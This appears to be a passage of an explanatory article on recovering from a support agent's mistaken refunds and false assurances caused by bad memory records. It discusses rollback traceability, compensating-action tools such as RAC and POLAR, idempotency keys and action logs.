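Because other jobs can run in between, another customer may buy the kettle before the team reserves it again in the second step, and no compensating action on this order will bring it back. A compensating action can also fail, for example because the customer's card has expired. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes it as a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures.

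A strict saga would run all four compensating actions, but here the team should pause after the first, which reopens the colleague's task. The kettle did arrive cracked, so the colleague may well decide the customer is due a refund. In that case the payment was right, although version B made it for a bad reason. Taking back £40 only to pay it again would waste staff time and could overdraw the customer's account. The team would then only have to correct the memory record and permanently release the replacement kettle.

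If the colleague decides that no refund was due, asking for the money can still cost more than it brings in. Let a be the amount, p the chance that the customer repays it, s the cost of the staff time, q the chance that the request drives her away and v what she is worth to the shop. Asking pays only if

p × a > s + q × v

Suppose 70% of customers would repay if asked, the staff time costs £10 and a customer is worth £200. Asking for repayment of a £40 kettle is worthwhile only if fewer than 9% of customers leave as a result, because 0.7 × 40 − 10 = 18 and 18 / 200 = 9%. For a £400 fridge, asking is worthwhile even if every customer leaves. The shop should probably write off the kettles and send a correction only where a customer would otherwise expect something they won't receive.

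### Recording which memories an action relied on

The team can do none of this until it has found the 55 conversations. As in the trial, a log of the records added to each prompt leads to them. To connect those records to what version B did, the log has to hold, for every action with an outside effect:

- the action itself, its inputs and its result, such as the payment reference
- the customer, the session and the agent version
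- the identifier and exact text version of every memory record in the prompt
- the compensating action, if there is one

Ding and colleagues call this property *rollback traceability*. Once someone finds a bad record, they can follow the links to a limited set of decisions to check.

The log will include some harmless cases, because a record in the prompt may not have influenced the action. The team could instead ask the model which records it used, but its answer may be wrong, and missing a case is worse than spending a few minutes reading harmless ones. Mraz and colleagues also favour recording everything an agent observes through its tools and inputs.

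Records must also link to each other. After paying the refund, version B may save "Kettle settled, no replacement needed." That record isn't a false promise, so a search for false promises misses it, and a later conversation may rely on it to refuse the customer a replacement. If each record lists the records that were in the prompt when the memory writer saved it, the team can trace everything that relied on the first false promise, directly or through other records.

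Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, just 27 provide some form of rollback. All 27 date from 2025 or 2026, and even among the 2026 works the share is 9.5%. Only the ability to undo effects outside the agent would help with a refund already paid, and Ding and colleagues judge that ability to be rarer than the total of 27 suggests.

The count is also uncertain. When a second coder classified 236 of the works without seeing the first coder's labels, the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. It matters more for a support team that Ding and colleagues found no work that reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. Benchmarks that let agents act on simulated outside systems check whether the action was right, but they don't score whether the agent kept the information someone would need to undo it.

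### Tools that come with their own undo

Some systems from 2026 attach compensating actions to an agent's tools. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works with existing agent software and needs no change to the agent's code.

1. RAC records each tool call in a log before the call runs, and adds the result afterwards.
2. If a call fails, RAC tries again when the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool.
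3. If nothing works, it goes through the completed calls in reverse order and runs the paired undo tool for each. For a flight booking, it runs the cancellation tool with the reference from the original booking.
4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent can carry on from there.

Developers can name the pairs in the agent's settings or in the description of the tool. Otherwise a language model works them out.

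Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, with an agent whose prompt explained how to recover from failures, and with SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the job and its compensations in advance. The first three tests below are customer-service tasks, where handing the task over to a person can count as success. In the fourth, the agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two.

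| Test | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |
| Group booking, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Group booking, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC's gain over a plain agent is large, and prompting alone helped little in the reported tests. RAC's advantage over SagaLLM is mostly that it uses fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). SagaLLM often used several times as many on a set of planning tasks, although it used fewer than RAC on the telecom tasks. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. The group booking is the test closest to the shop's problem, but it was run three times per model, and no run on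 the stronger model succeeded.

RAC has two limits that its designers acknowledge. If it finds no undo tool for a call, it assumes the call had no side effects, so a rollback would skip a sent e-mail. It also always undoes everything, so the shop would reclaim refunds that were due along with those that were not.

A third, more important limit here is that RAC starts work when something fails, and version B's refunds succeeded. Developers can add their own checks for errors in meaning, but a check based only on the conversation and the memory would pass because the payment matched the promise. RAC's log also omits the memory records that led to each call. The support team could use the list of paired tools but would need its own way to decide what to undo.

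It may be better to stop a doubtful action before it happens. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each planned tool call from 0 to 1 by how well a later action could reverse it. A call with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one that can be offset at a loss scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses anything below 0.80. If the people who set the scores estimated a 30% loss on reclaiming a refund, the refund would score at most 0.7 and the agent could not pay it. An e-mail would score 0 and also be refused.

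Kang and colleagues tested six models on the same three kinds of customer-service task, and such strictness improved task scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points and the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse. The scores measure finished tasks, not prevented harm, so they may understate the value of the refusals.

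A narrower rule would suit the shop. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that an agent's permissions should depend on what it has read earlier in the session. For example, an agent that has read confidential text might lose the right to send anything outside the company. Similarly, the software could block payments in any conversation whose prompt contains an unaudited record. Simpler still, the payment tool could accept only refunds that a colleague has approved in the payment system. Version B could then still have repeated the false promise, but it could not have paid the refund.

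### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Restoring memory can also cause new mistaken actions. Suppose a colleague approves a refund for a toaster on Monday and the agent saves the approval. On Tuesday version B pays the refund and saves "Refund paid for toaster." On Friday the team restores Monday's snapshot. When the customer asks about the toaster, version A finds an approval and no payment, so it pays the refund again.

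If one contact in 20 ended in a proper refund, version B paid 300 such refunds in the three days. About six of those customers a day would then contact an agent whose memory had no record of the payment. Replaying the saved conversations restores most of these records, but not those of payments that went through after the conversation ended.

Payment services guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that the program sends with each request. The service ignores a second request with the same label. This works well for ordinary programs, which resend the same request after a failure. But as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent's model writes the request anew each time. If the software computes the key from the request's text, "£40, damaged toaster" and "£40.00, toaster arrived broken" get different keys, and the service pays both.

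The key should therefore come from facts that don't change, such as the order number, the item and the type of action. This creates a smaller problem when a customer is due two partial refunds on one item, because both would get the same key. The second refund should go to a person, who can approve it under a new key.

The team also needs a log of completed actions, which ordinary software keeps and checks. It works as follows.

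1. The log is stored apart from the agent's memory, so restoring the memory doesn't change it.
2. Before a payment, the software looks for an entry with the same key. If it finds a completed one, it returns the old result to the agent and sends nothing.
3. If there is no entry, the software writes one marked "pending", sends the request, and then marks the entry "completed" with the payment reference.
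4. If it finds a pending entry, it asks the payment service whether the payment went through.

The last step is necessary because the software may crash or lose its connection after the service has paid but before the reply arrives. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* explains that an action may have happened even if the software receives an error message. A log on the shop's side cannot replace a duplicate check by the service. For this reason, *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system that keeps such records, makes no general claim that every outside action will happen exactly once.

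The log should cover permissions too. Ding and colleagues warn that a restored agent can regain a permission it has already used. If a manager permitted one goodwill voucher and the agent issued it after the snapshot, the restored store shows the permission as unused.

Mraz and colleagues would go further and log every model output and tool response. An agent resuming a failed task would then receive the logged results up to the point of failure, so the model wouldn't have to generate them again. This helps with an interrupted task but not with the support team's problem, because the team wants version A to decide differently from version B.

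### Whether databases have the same problem

If a migration writes wrong prices into a table, the shop charges customers the wrong amounts, and correcting the table does not refund them. The lender in Walker's account had a related problem when its restored loan applications no longer matched the decisions stored elsewhere. A database fault can also do far more damage in a short time. One nightly job that reads a bad table can send 10,000 wrong invoices, compared with version B's 55 conversations in three days.

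Database migrations and an agent's memory writes differ in how routinely a write leads to an outside action, and in whether engineers can tell in advance which writes will. A migration usually changes only tables. The programs that act on those tables are fixed code, so if a migration changes prices, an engineer can find the programs that read the price column, pause them, check the new prices and restart them. Even a busy team runs migrations far less often than customers contact it.

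The support agent writes 8,000 records a day and reads them back in the conversations where it acts. If one contact in four leads to a payment, an e-mail or a changed order, the agent takes 500 outside actions a day with memory in the prompt. Any record can influence any of these actions, because the model reads the records together as text. Pausing every program that reads the refund note would mean pausing the agent itself, since no other program reads it.

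Outside services aren't ready for this either. Mraz and colleagues note that most were built for people, whose requests are infrequent, deliberate and mostly right. They propose that services treat an agent's request as tentative until someone confirms it. A refund could then wait a day before the money moves, and when the team withdrew version B, it could cancel any refunds still waiting. Customers would wait a day longer for every refund, even the correct ones, and if the team took three days to notice a fault, two days of mistaken refunds would already have been paid.

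A shop can make its agent more like an ordinary database program by letting payments depend only on approved entries in the payment system. This would have prevented the 20 refunds in the example, but not the 35 false assurances. Telling a customer something is also an outside action, and a support agent does it in every conversation.
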